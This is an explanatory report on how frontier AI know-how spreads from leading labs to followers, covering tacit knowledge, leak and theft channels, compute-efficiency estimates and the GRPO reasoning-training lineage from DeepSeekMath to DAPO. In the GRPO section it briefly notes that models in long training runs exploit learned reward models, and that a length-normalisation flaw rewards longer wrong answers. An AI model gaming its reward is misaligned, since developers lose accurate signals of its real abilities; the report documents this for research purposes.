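# How frontier AI know-how spreads beyond the leading labs

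## What counts as frontier AI know-how, and how it can spread

Frontier AI know-how is the knowledge, written or unwritten, that a developer needs to build an AI system as capable as the best in existence. It does not include the chips that do the computing or the finished system. A frontier lab is a developer whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached so far. A follower is a developer that is behind the frontier labs and trying to catch up. Know-how passes from frontier labs to followers through papers, conversation, job changes, shared suppliers, leaks and theft, and it can do so even if the labs never release their models.

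The spread of know-how matters for catastrophic risk because a leading lab's restraint has less effect if others soon learn to build the same system. Suppose a frontier lab finds that its newest model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and decides not to release it. If followers need five years to build an equivalent, governments have that long to prepare. But the decision achieves very little if followers need only six months and one of them is careless. The same is true when a lab slows down because it doubts that it can control what it is building.

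The spread of know-how also has benefits. It allows more companies to compete, and it lets outsiders check a lab's claims and study safety using methods close to those the lab uses. Some techniques improve both capability and safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made language models more useful and easier to align with what their developers wanted. Had it stayed secret, other developers would have missed both benefits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, says it is "highly contested" whether the wide diffusion of such general improvements does more good than harm.

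### Building a frontier model

A large language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which predicts each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

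Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a rule or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes OpenAI's o3 as pretrained on a huge volume of human data, then trained by reinforcement learning with feedback on its solutions to difficult problems.

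Frontier AI development draws on four inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Data includes the pretraining text and the tasks and examples for post-training. Algorithmic insights are techniques or design choices that materially improve an AI system. Talent is the people who can make the other inputs work together. The inputs can partly replace one another. According to the RAND study, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for language models released between 2012 and 2023.

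### Five things a follower might obtain

Some kinds of know-how are worth much more to a follower than others. The use of large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason shows these differences well.

The least a follower can obtain is an existence proof, which shows that something can be done but not how. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. *T1* (2025), a paper on the same method, recounts that earlier studies had suggested reinforcement learning brought only modest gains on complex reasoning and did not scale well. After o1, a team whose first attempts failed had reason to keep going. The sociologist Harry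 Collins describes the same effect among physicists, one of whom told him of a notoriously fiddly laser, "Once you know it will go you can do it." In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins argues that the surer a scientist is that a rival's result is genuine, the longer that scientist will keep trying to repeat it.

An idea is worth more, and can still be stated in one sentence. In this case, the idea is to apply reinforcement learning at large scale to the model's chain of thought, and then let the model think for longer when it answers. OpenAI disclosed this much in its announcement, and added that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning or more thinking time.

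A full recipe contains the settings, the data mixture and the order of steps. OpenAI did not publish one for o1. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published a technical report on its own reasoning model, R1, but a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong found that the report left out a good deal. In *DAPO* (2025), the team started from a public base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and applied a published algorithm called GRPO. For each mathematics question the model writes a group of answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and the algorithm compares each reward *r* with the rest of its group:

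$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This plain version scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 with the same base model.

The team then looked for the causes and found that the model learned nothing from a question when all 16 of its answers were correct, because every reward equaled the average and every advantage was zero. This happened more often as the model improved, so the team kept sampling until each batch held only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. Another problem was a standard limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a word fragment. At the usual setting of 0.2, a fragment with a probability of 0.01 can rise only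 to 0.012. Rare fragments therefore stayed rare, and the model's answers grew nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 helped. With these and other changes, the score reached 50 in half the training steps that DeepSeek had used.

This comparison covers only one contest and one base model, and outsiders can't tell from it which of these fixes DeepSeek had used. Still, the 17-point gap between the first attempt and DeepSeek's result is a rough measure of how much a recipe can add to an idea. The example also shows that a competent follower can sometimes work out the missing parts alone.

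An artefact is something the follower can use directly, such as code, a dataset or model weights. The *DAPO* team released its training code and about 17,000 mathematics questions, so another developer with enough hardware can run the method without first finding the faults. Weights are a finished product rather than know-how, but they spread through some of the same channels, and whoever holds them can run the model at once. An insight doesn't provide a working model, but a developer can apply it to successive generations of its own models, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

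Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have but have not written down. In the running example, it is the experience that leads an engineer to check whether the model's answers have become too alike when a score is disappointing. Published reports leave most of this out. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a training guide from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, they show only what worked and omit the late-night debugging and the sudden jumps in a model's error. Tunstall, who co-wrote the guide, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

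### Why tacit knowledge resists copying

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of this idea in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote that there are things "that we know but cannot tell", such as how to ride a bicycle. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a false explanation. A teacher can describe parts of the skill, but the pupil has to put them together, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. Polanyi thought the same was true of intellectual skills. A medical student can learn every symptom of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to recognise it in a patient.

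Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The equipment was fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and later five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved people moving for a longer period. Go-betweens were useful only if they had built the laser themselves. Scientists twice told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but no laser.

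Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that what scientists publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But often the builders did not know which details mattered. Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor in his Physics Today *Q&A*. A scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally set it on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser did not work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode. Builders also sometimes thought a detail mattered when it did not. One source laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which defeated one laboratory altogether, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete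 success.

In his later study Collins separated five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact:

- tricks that the expert conceals, or that a journal has no room for;
- details that neither side thinks to raise;
- things that people can show but not describe;
- habits whose importance the expert has not noticed;
- abilities, such as forming a grammatical sentence, that people use without knowing how.

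Simply disclosing information helps only with tricks that were being concealed. His example was a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. A Moscow group had reported it about twenty years before a Glasgow group matched it in 1999, after exchanging visits with the Russians. The Glasgow group learned patience, among other things. They had tended to accept a figure after a morning of consistent runs, while their Russian colleague would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

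How far these findings apply to AI is uncertain. Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field was unusually well suited to his argument. Software also differs from laboratory equipment because a working program contains every setting, including those its author thought trivial, so a follower who has the code avoids the problem of the misplaced capacitor. But the code does not supply the judgment needed to adapt it to a larger model, different chips or new data, where the old settings may fail. Tacit knowledge therefore probably matters more to followers that want to keep pace with the frontier than to those repeating a result whose code is public.

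### Why a lab cannot lock up insights as it can weights

A lab can keep model weights on a small number of secured servers and monitor what leaves them, but algorithmic insights are more widely scattered. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they are found on developers' hard drives, in documentation, collaboration tools and messages, and in the memories of researchers and executives. The same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in several people's heads, and each copy can leak in a different way.

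How exposed an insight is depends on its size, how many employees need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can detect it from the product. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to copy out of a lab, but a tuning trick may take only two sentences to explain. Anyone who used a reasoning model could see that such models were possible, while some training methods leave no visible trace in the product.

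The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. Participants in the RAND workshop said that the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The study relies on the judgment of 20 experts rather than a count of actual losses, but the mechanism's simplicity hardly depends on how many experts were asked. The study presents protection as possible and describes five levels of it.

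### The channels and four tests

A channel is a way for know-how or capability to pass from one developer to another. The table gives the usual legal position for each channel, though this varies by country and contract.

| Channel | What it mainly carries | Does the sender intend it? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, technical reports and published code | Ideas, some recipes, code | Yes | Generally |
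| Announcements, talks and conversation | Existence proofs, ideas, occasional details | Announcements and talks, yes; remarks in conversation, often not | Generally, unless someone reveals a trade secret |
| Researchers who change employers | Tacit knowledge, ideas, remembered parts of recipes | The researcher may; the old employer does not | The move generally is; taking files or trade secrets is not |
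| Chip makers, cloud providers and investors | Engineering practice, knowledge of plans and scale | In part | Within the limits of confidentiality agreements |
| Data and evaluation firms | Types of data, task designs, grading methods | In part | Within the limits of confidentiality agreements |
| Distillation (training on a rival model's outputs) | Some of the rival's capability, little of its method | Usually not | Often against the provider's terms; the wider law is unsettled |
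| Leaks | Documents, code, weights | The owner does not | Often a breach of duty; an owner's own mistake may break no law |
| Theft | Anything stored, including weights | No | No |

Followers also discover things for themselves, as the *DAPO* team did. Independent discovery limits what any channel can add, though it is not a channel itself. If a follower would have found a technique within six months anyway, a leak saves it six months at most.

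Every channel can be judged by what it carries, how fast it works, whom it helps, and the downsides of blocking it. People all over the world can learn from an announcement within hours that a result is possible, but they may learn almost nothing about how to achieve it. A researcher who changes jobs helps only one employer, but can bring judgment that no document contains.

How much a group gains from frontier know-how depends on what it already has. A stolen training recipe is of little use to a group without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though the group could sell it to someone better equipped. Cheap post-training techniques are a partial exception, because a small team can apply them to a model whose weights are already public.

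Rules that block a channel, such as limits on who may read a document or whom a researcher may talk to, also slow the lab's own work, including its work on safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the highest levels of protection, guarding insights will disrupt work more than guarding weights. They reason that insights exist in people and conversations, so protecting them means restricting much more of the ordinary working day.

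## How much know-how is worth to a follower

The common argument for guarding frontier know-how, that followers will catch up if it leaks, rests on three premises that are each only partly true: the leader is ahead because of what it knows, the follower can use what it learns, and the knowledge helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

### Compute and efficiency

A simple model separates the part of a lead that comes from know-how from the part that comes from chips:

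$$\text{effective compute} = \text{compute} \times \text{efficiency}$$

Efficiency here means how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute, compared with a standard method. Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a secret training method that triples its efficiency, while a follower has 1 unit and the standard method. The leader's effective compute is 10 × 3 = 30 and the follower's is 1, a ratio of 30. If the method leaks, the follower's effective compute rises to 3 and the ratio falls to 10, which is the leader's remaining advantage from having more compute.

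The leak also saves the follower time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A follower whose compute grew at that rate would need a little over nine months (ln 3 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.8 years) to triple its effective compute without the secret method. Losing nine months of its lead is much more serious for a lab that is one year ahead than for one that is five years ahead.

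### How much of the lead is know-how

The numbers in this example are invented. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to estimate the real ones from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

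$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. The term δ is the effect of the release period, which stands for methods the whole field has learned. The term ν is the effect of the developer, or its "secret sauce", and ε is the part of the individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

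Any of these effects can be expressed as a multiple of compute. The estimate of β<sub>c</sub> is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, so a small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute (10<sup>1.41/0.79</sup>) to match the score of a typical Microsoft model from the same period.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. Over the same period, methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

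Know-how mattered more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and private methods contributed about as much to this as shared ones. Efficiency also varied within each firm. After adjusting for release date, a firm's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

These results count against the idea that a leading lab owes its position mainly to a few secrets, but they don't show how much a follower would gain from a leak.

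The 80 to 90% figure mostly describes how the best models improved over about two years. When compute has grown 5,000-fold, almost any method looks minor by comparison. Two labs with similar numbers of chips in the same month may still differ mainly in know-how.

The estimates are also least precise for the labs whose secrets matter most. The regression coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer and Anthropic about 9 times, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients, so the data are compatible with a very large advantage or with none. One reason is that closed labs rarely publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outsider's estimates for some of the largest models. An estimate that is ten times too high makes a model look a tenth as efficient as it is. When the team left these models out, compute remained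 the main driver of frontier performance.

A regression of this kind also can't fully separate compute from know-how, because a lab needs know-how to use a lot of compute. The regression counts the skill of keeping thousands of chips working together on one training run for months as compute, but a lab without that skill can't train the largest models, however many chips it buys.

The opposite error is also possible. The compute figure for each model comes from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. If a small model learned from the outputs of a much larger one, the figure leaves out the larger model's compute, and the small model's developer appears to have a clever method. A developer that prepared its models for this test would also look more efficient than it is. The 41-fold spread within firms is also ambiguous, since it could come from failed experiments, models built for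 special purposes, or techniques that a lab used on only some models.

The main analysis leaves out reasoning models such as o1 because the data did not cover the compute they use while answering. When the researchers added ten of them, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reasoning is probably the clearest recent case of a new method advancing the frontier, so the main figures may understate what the best secrets are worth.

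### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some methods help much more when a developer has more compute, whereas the worked example assumed that the secret method triples efficiency for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and small models of an older design, the LSTM, and measured how well they predicted text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly loose target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, which took more compute for both designs.

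Most of the other improvements they tested gave about the same gain at every size, and all of them together were worth less than a factor of 10. When the researchers extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, two changes explained 88% of the gains they could account for, measured in logarithms. These were the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million weights. From it, they concluded that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

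In the worked example, the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. Suppose the secret still triples the leader's efficiency but helps the follower less. The table shows how this changes the value of the leak.

| Gain at the follower's scale | Follower's effective compute after the leak | Leader's remaining advantage | Time the leak saves the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 10 to 1 | About 9 months |
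| 1.5x | 1.5 | 20 to 1 | About 3 months |
| None | 1 | 30 to 1 | None yet |

The leak in the last row could still do harm. If a government later gives the follower 10 units of compute, the method will immediately triple the follower's efficiency. A secret of this kind is worth a great deal to a state that can build data centres, even if it is worth little to a small group.

Small developers may also fail to recognise such a method when they see it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, cites multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its benefits were not obvious. It became important once models grew. Josephson argues that developers with a lot of compute have an advantage in research because they can test ideas at the scale where the best ones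 begin to work.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible with only eight H100s, which are high-end AI chips, or with only the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The inventors of the transformer ran their experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. However, Barnett counted only the compute reported in the paper that introduced each idea, which leaves out failed attempts and often the later work showing that the idea still helped in much larger models.

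These findings are consistent with each other if good ideas are fairly easy to find but confirming that they work costs a lot. In that case, the most valuable thing a follower can learn from a frontier lab may be which of many published ideas still work at large scale. The lab could convey this in a few words, and the follower could otherwise learn it only by paying for the tests.

### Whether a follower can use what it learns

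Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that firms build it partly by doing their own research. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, Lisp, much more effectively than beginners did. They also warned that a firm that does not invest in a field early may never catch up, because it won't understand what others discover.

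A leaked recipe should be worth most to the followers closest to the frontier, because a lab that already trains large models can see at once which parts of a rival's method are new and has the staff to test them.

Studies of earlier industries give a rough baseline for how fast know-how spreads. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Edwin Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. The details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

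Learning how something works is quicker than building it. The Yale survey (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) covered 650 research managers in 130 industries. In most industries, the typical manager said rivals needed one to three years to duplicate a major innovation. The closest match to a secret training method is probably a major new process without a patent. Managers in 110 of 127 industries said duplicating such a process would cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development. Most thought only a few firms were capable of duplication, typically three to five for a major innovation.

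In another study, described in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield and his colleagues looked at 48 new products. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation. In those cases, the innovator often had better know-how, which came from long experience with related products and was not revealed in patents.

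The Yale survey also asked managers to rate seven ways of learning about a rival's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Levin and colleagues reported these averages:

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.07 | 4.83 |
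| Publications or technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the rival's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Managers rated a firm's own research highest, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters, but the ratings differed widely between industries. In a group of 43 industries, they rated hiring a rival's researchers as the best way to learn about its processes (an average of 5.1), followed by talking to its employees (4.8). Frontier AI may belong with this group, since so much of its know-how is tacit. The ratings are only managers' opinions about their own industries, and the survey left out firms without publicly traded securities, including most start-ups.

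Imitation should be slower in AI than in these industries in some respects, but quicker in others. The costs Mansfield measured included factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing, whereas an AI developer that already has the chips can use a new method in its next training run. Code can be copied perfectly, unlike the laser that Collins studied. A follower can also train its own model on a rival's outputs, and few other industries have a similar way to learn from the finished product.

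On the other hand, at the rate in the RAND study, efficiency doubles about every eight months, so the field as a whole gains a factor of 3 in about 13 months. If a secret that triples efficiency takes a year to leak, the leader may well have found another by then, and some followers may have discovered the first one themselves.

### Whether it helps the follower more than the leader

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers a lab with about a tenth of the compute of its leading rivals. This gap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such a lab can compensate in three ways: invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve its own. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the lab more than it helps the leaders, because a method that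 doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the gap at tenfold.

Invention is the only one of the three that could put the follower ahead. A shortage of compute encourages a lab to use it efficiently, and a lab with smaller training runs can take more risks with each one. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that scaling laws, modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

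Copying clearly happens, as it did with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about its design was public. On one measure of accuracy, the team's system scored about 80 and AlphaFold 2 about 90. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Still, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, for three main reasons. Economists find that firms benefit only modestly from their rivals' research. In one study, when other firms working on similar technology spent 10% more on research, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3%. Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving. Finally, leading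 labs learn from smaller ones too, by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Market value is a poor measure of technical capability, and Epoch AI says the comparison is indirect. Training does cause a delay, but a short one. The point about ideas travelling both ways explains why the gap in the worked example does not fall below 10, but it is irrelevant to the fall from 30 to 10, because the leader already has the leaked method and only the follower gains from it.

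Copying could also save more compute than the worked example allows, because labs use much of their compute on experiments. Suppose the follower uses three-quarters of its 1 unit this way. If leaked results let it skip two-thirds of those experiments, it could triple its final training run from 0.25 units to 0.75. This would work best for a lab content to copy, since a lab that stops experimenting will discover little. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that what they learn from others has not replaced their own testing. It may have replaced some of that testing, but their compute use alone isn't enough to tell how much.

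The remaining route, using the leaders' models, does favour the follower. A leader gains little from imitating its own model, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that a follower may be able to get close to that model's abilities with several times less compute. Epoch AI still concludes that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably can't keep up at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this. It also expects leaders to gain more from using AI in their own research, because they can run more copies of the best models. Leaders would then be using their compute to produce know-how, and a single leak would lose its value sooner.

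All this concerns the race between labs, where only the relative gap matters. Many catastrophic risks depend instead on whether a follower can reach a particular dangerous level of capability at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each developer gets better performance from the compute it has. The developer with the most compute therefore tends to reach a new capability first, and has moved further ahead by the time others reach it.

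Suppose that, in the worked example, a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon requires 3 units of effective compute. The follower can build it only after the method leaks, even though the leader is still ten times ahead. The follower could still build it if the leak had somehow tripled the leader's efficiency as well. A leak can therefore undo a leading lab's decision to hold back a dangerous capability without bringing any follower close to the frontier. The leader's remaining advantage helps only if the lab, or a government working with it, uses that advantage to prepare defences before the follower has the capability.

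## Papers, technical reports and published code

Publication is the most open way for know-how to spread. A lab deliberately releases a paper, technical report or code that anyone can read, and nobody can withdraw it once others have copies. A frontier lab that publishes a method therefore makes it available to careful and careless followers at the same time. The lab can choose only whether to publish, how much and when.

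A paper about a new model usually gives the architecture, the training objective (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower) and some of the settings. It usually omits the exact mixture of training data, the runs that failed, and much of the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. Published code fills some of these gaps, because a program can't run without its settings, but labs are less willing to release code than papers.

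### How GPT-3 spread

The most detailed history of this channel concerns GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. OpenAI kept the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, to find out how other developers matched its capability. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design, similar or better abilities, and at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations in training.

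DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. Outsiders could not obtain a model about as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper, when Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, to researchers who applied for them. OPT-175B's accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also set out to replicate GPT-3 but managed only a smaller model.

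| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent about an eighth as much on compute as OpenAI had, but the GPT-3 paper accounts for only part of the saving. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and by 2022 Meta could also use two more years of public research and software.

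Compute was still the main obstacle for most developers, followed by a shortage of people who could train models the size of GPT-3. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, and the low end of his range is three times. Salaries don't fully reflect how hard such people are to find. More skill could partly make up for less compute, and vice versa. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute, because a team would have had to use its chips very efficiently and get almost everything right the first time. He thinks $10 million would have been enough for about four people with two years' collective experience of training large models.

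Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up the spread of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software for large-scale training, such as Nvidia's Megatron code. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. So they needed little from the GPT-3 paper beyond proof that such a model could be built and a reason to spend the money.

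Published details mattered more to weaker followers. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a model's settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. EleutherAI copied many of its settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks, probably because Meta had more engineers who could write it themselves.

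Cottier based these estimates on public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts, and warns that many of the estimates span a factor of ten. All nine cases are language models from the same few years.

Since then, the wait for an open equivalent has been much shorter in at least one important case. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably, about four months later. DeepSeek had an easier task than Meta because it already had a strong base model and only needed to teach it to reason. Small groups can also do more than they could in 2022, when Cottier was 85% confident that every known GPT-3-like model had come from a company with more than $10 million or a partnership involving one. Small groups still can't pretrain a frontier model, but they can now test new post-training methods on models that others have released.

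### GRPO, from paper to reproduction

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the *DAPO* experiments, shows how much know-how published papers can spread. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it in February 2024. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need the second model and saves a lot of memory and compute.

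For each question, training tries to raise this quantity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

The model writes *N* answers, and *L<sub>i</sub>* is the length of answer *i* in word fragments. The ratio ρ is a fragment's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. *A<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's advantage over the rest of its group, so training raises the total by making the fragments of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. The clip removes the benefit of moving ρ more than ε away from 1, to keep any single update from changing the model too much. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

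*DeepSeekMath* also gave the main settings, including 64 answers per question and a β of 0.04. The method raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This gain was useful but modest, and a follower who read the paper in 2024 had no strong reason to commit to the method.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) describes how DeepSeek applied the same algorithm to a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek replaced the learned reward model with simple rules, such as checking the final answer or running the model's code against tests, because a model in a long training run tends to find ways to exploit a learned reward model. It also let answers run to tens of thousands of tokens. Over 10,400 training steps, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed Chinese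 with English. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples at the start, a round of training on about 800,000 further examples, and more reinforcement learning.

The formula had been public for eleven months when the DeepSeek-R1 report showed that it worked at scale. Many groups then tried to reproduce the result. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed these attempts and noted that DeepSeek had not released its training data or the configuration of the main training stages.

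The groups filled many of these gaps themselves. *DAPO* appeared about two months after R1. Its team raised plain GRPO's AIME score by 20 points, 6 of which came from ignoring answers that the length limit had cut off. Plain GRPO had penalized these answers as wrong, even when the reasoning was sound. *SRPO* (2025) matched DAPO's AIME score a month later and slightly beat DeepSeek's comparable run on a coding test, 41.6 to 40.2.

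A later, fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* supplied many of the missing settings, including ε, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. DeepSeek had set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, whereas most developers used 0.2. A token's probability could therefore rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one update, rather than to 0.012. DeepSeek warned that too low a limit harms performance. The *DAPO* team had already found this independently, although it loosened the limit much less. Leaving ε out of the first version had therefore delayed a capable follower by two months at most.

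Outsiders also found mistakes in the published method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that dividing by the length of an answer weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, the penalty per token is 0.0006 for an answer of 1,000 tokens, but only a tenth of that for one of 10,000. The model therefore learns to write longer answers when it is wrong, which observers could mistake for deeper thought. The method also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A question the model gets right 15 times out of 16 counts about twice as much as one it gets right half the time.

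Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and trained a small model to a score of 43.3% in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents this repair as a change to one line of code. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a project that used the algorithm outside mathematics, to train a model to fix real software faults, with a success rate of 41%.

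| Training run | Base model | 2024 AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek, smaller run | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 47 |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 50 |
| *SRPO* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 43.3 |

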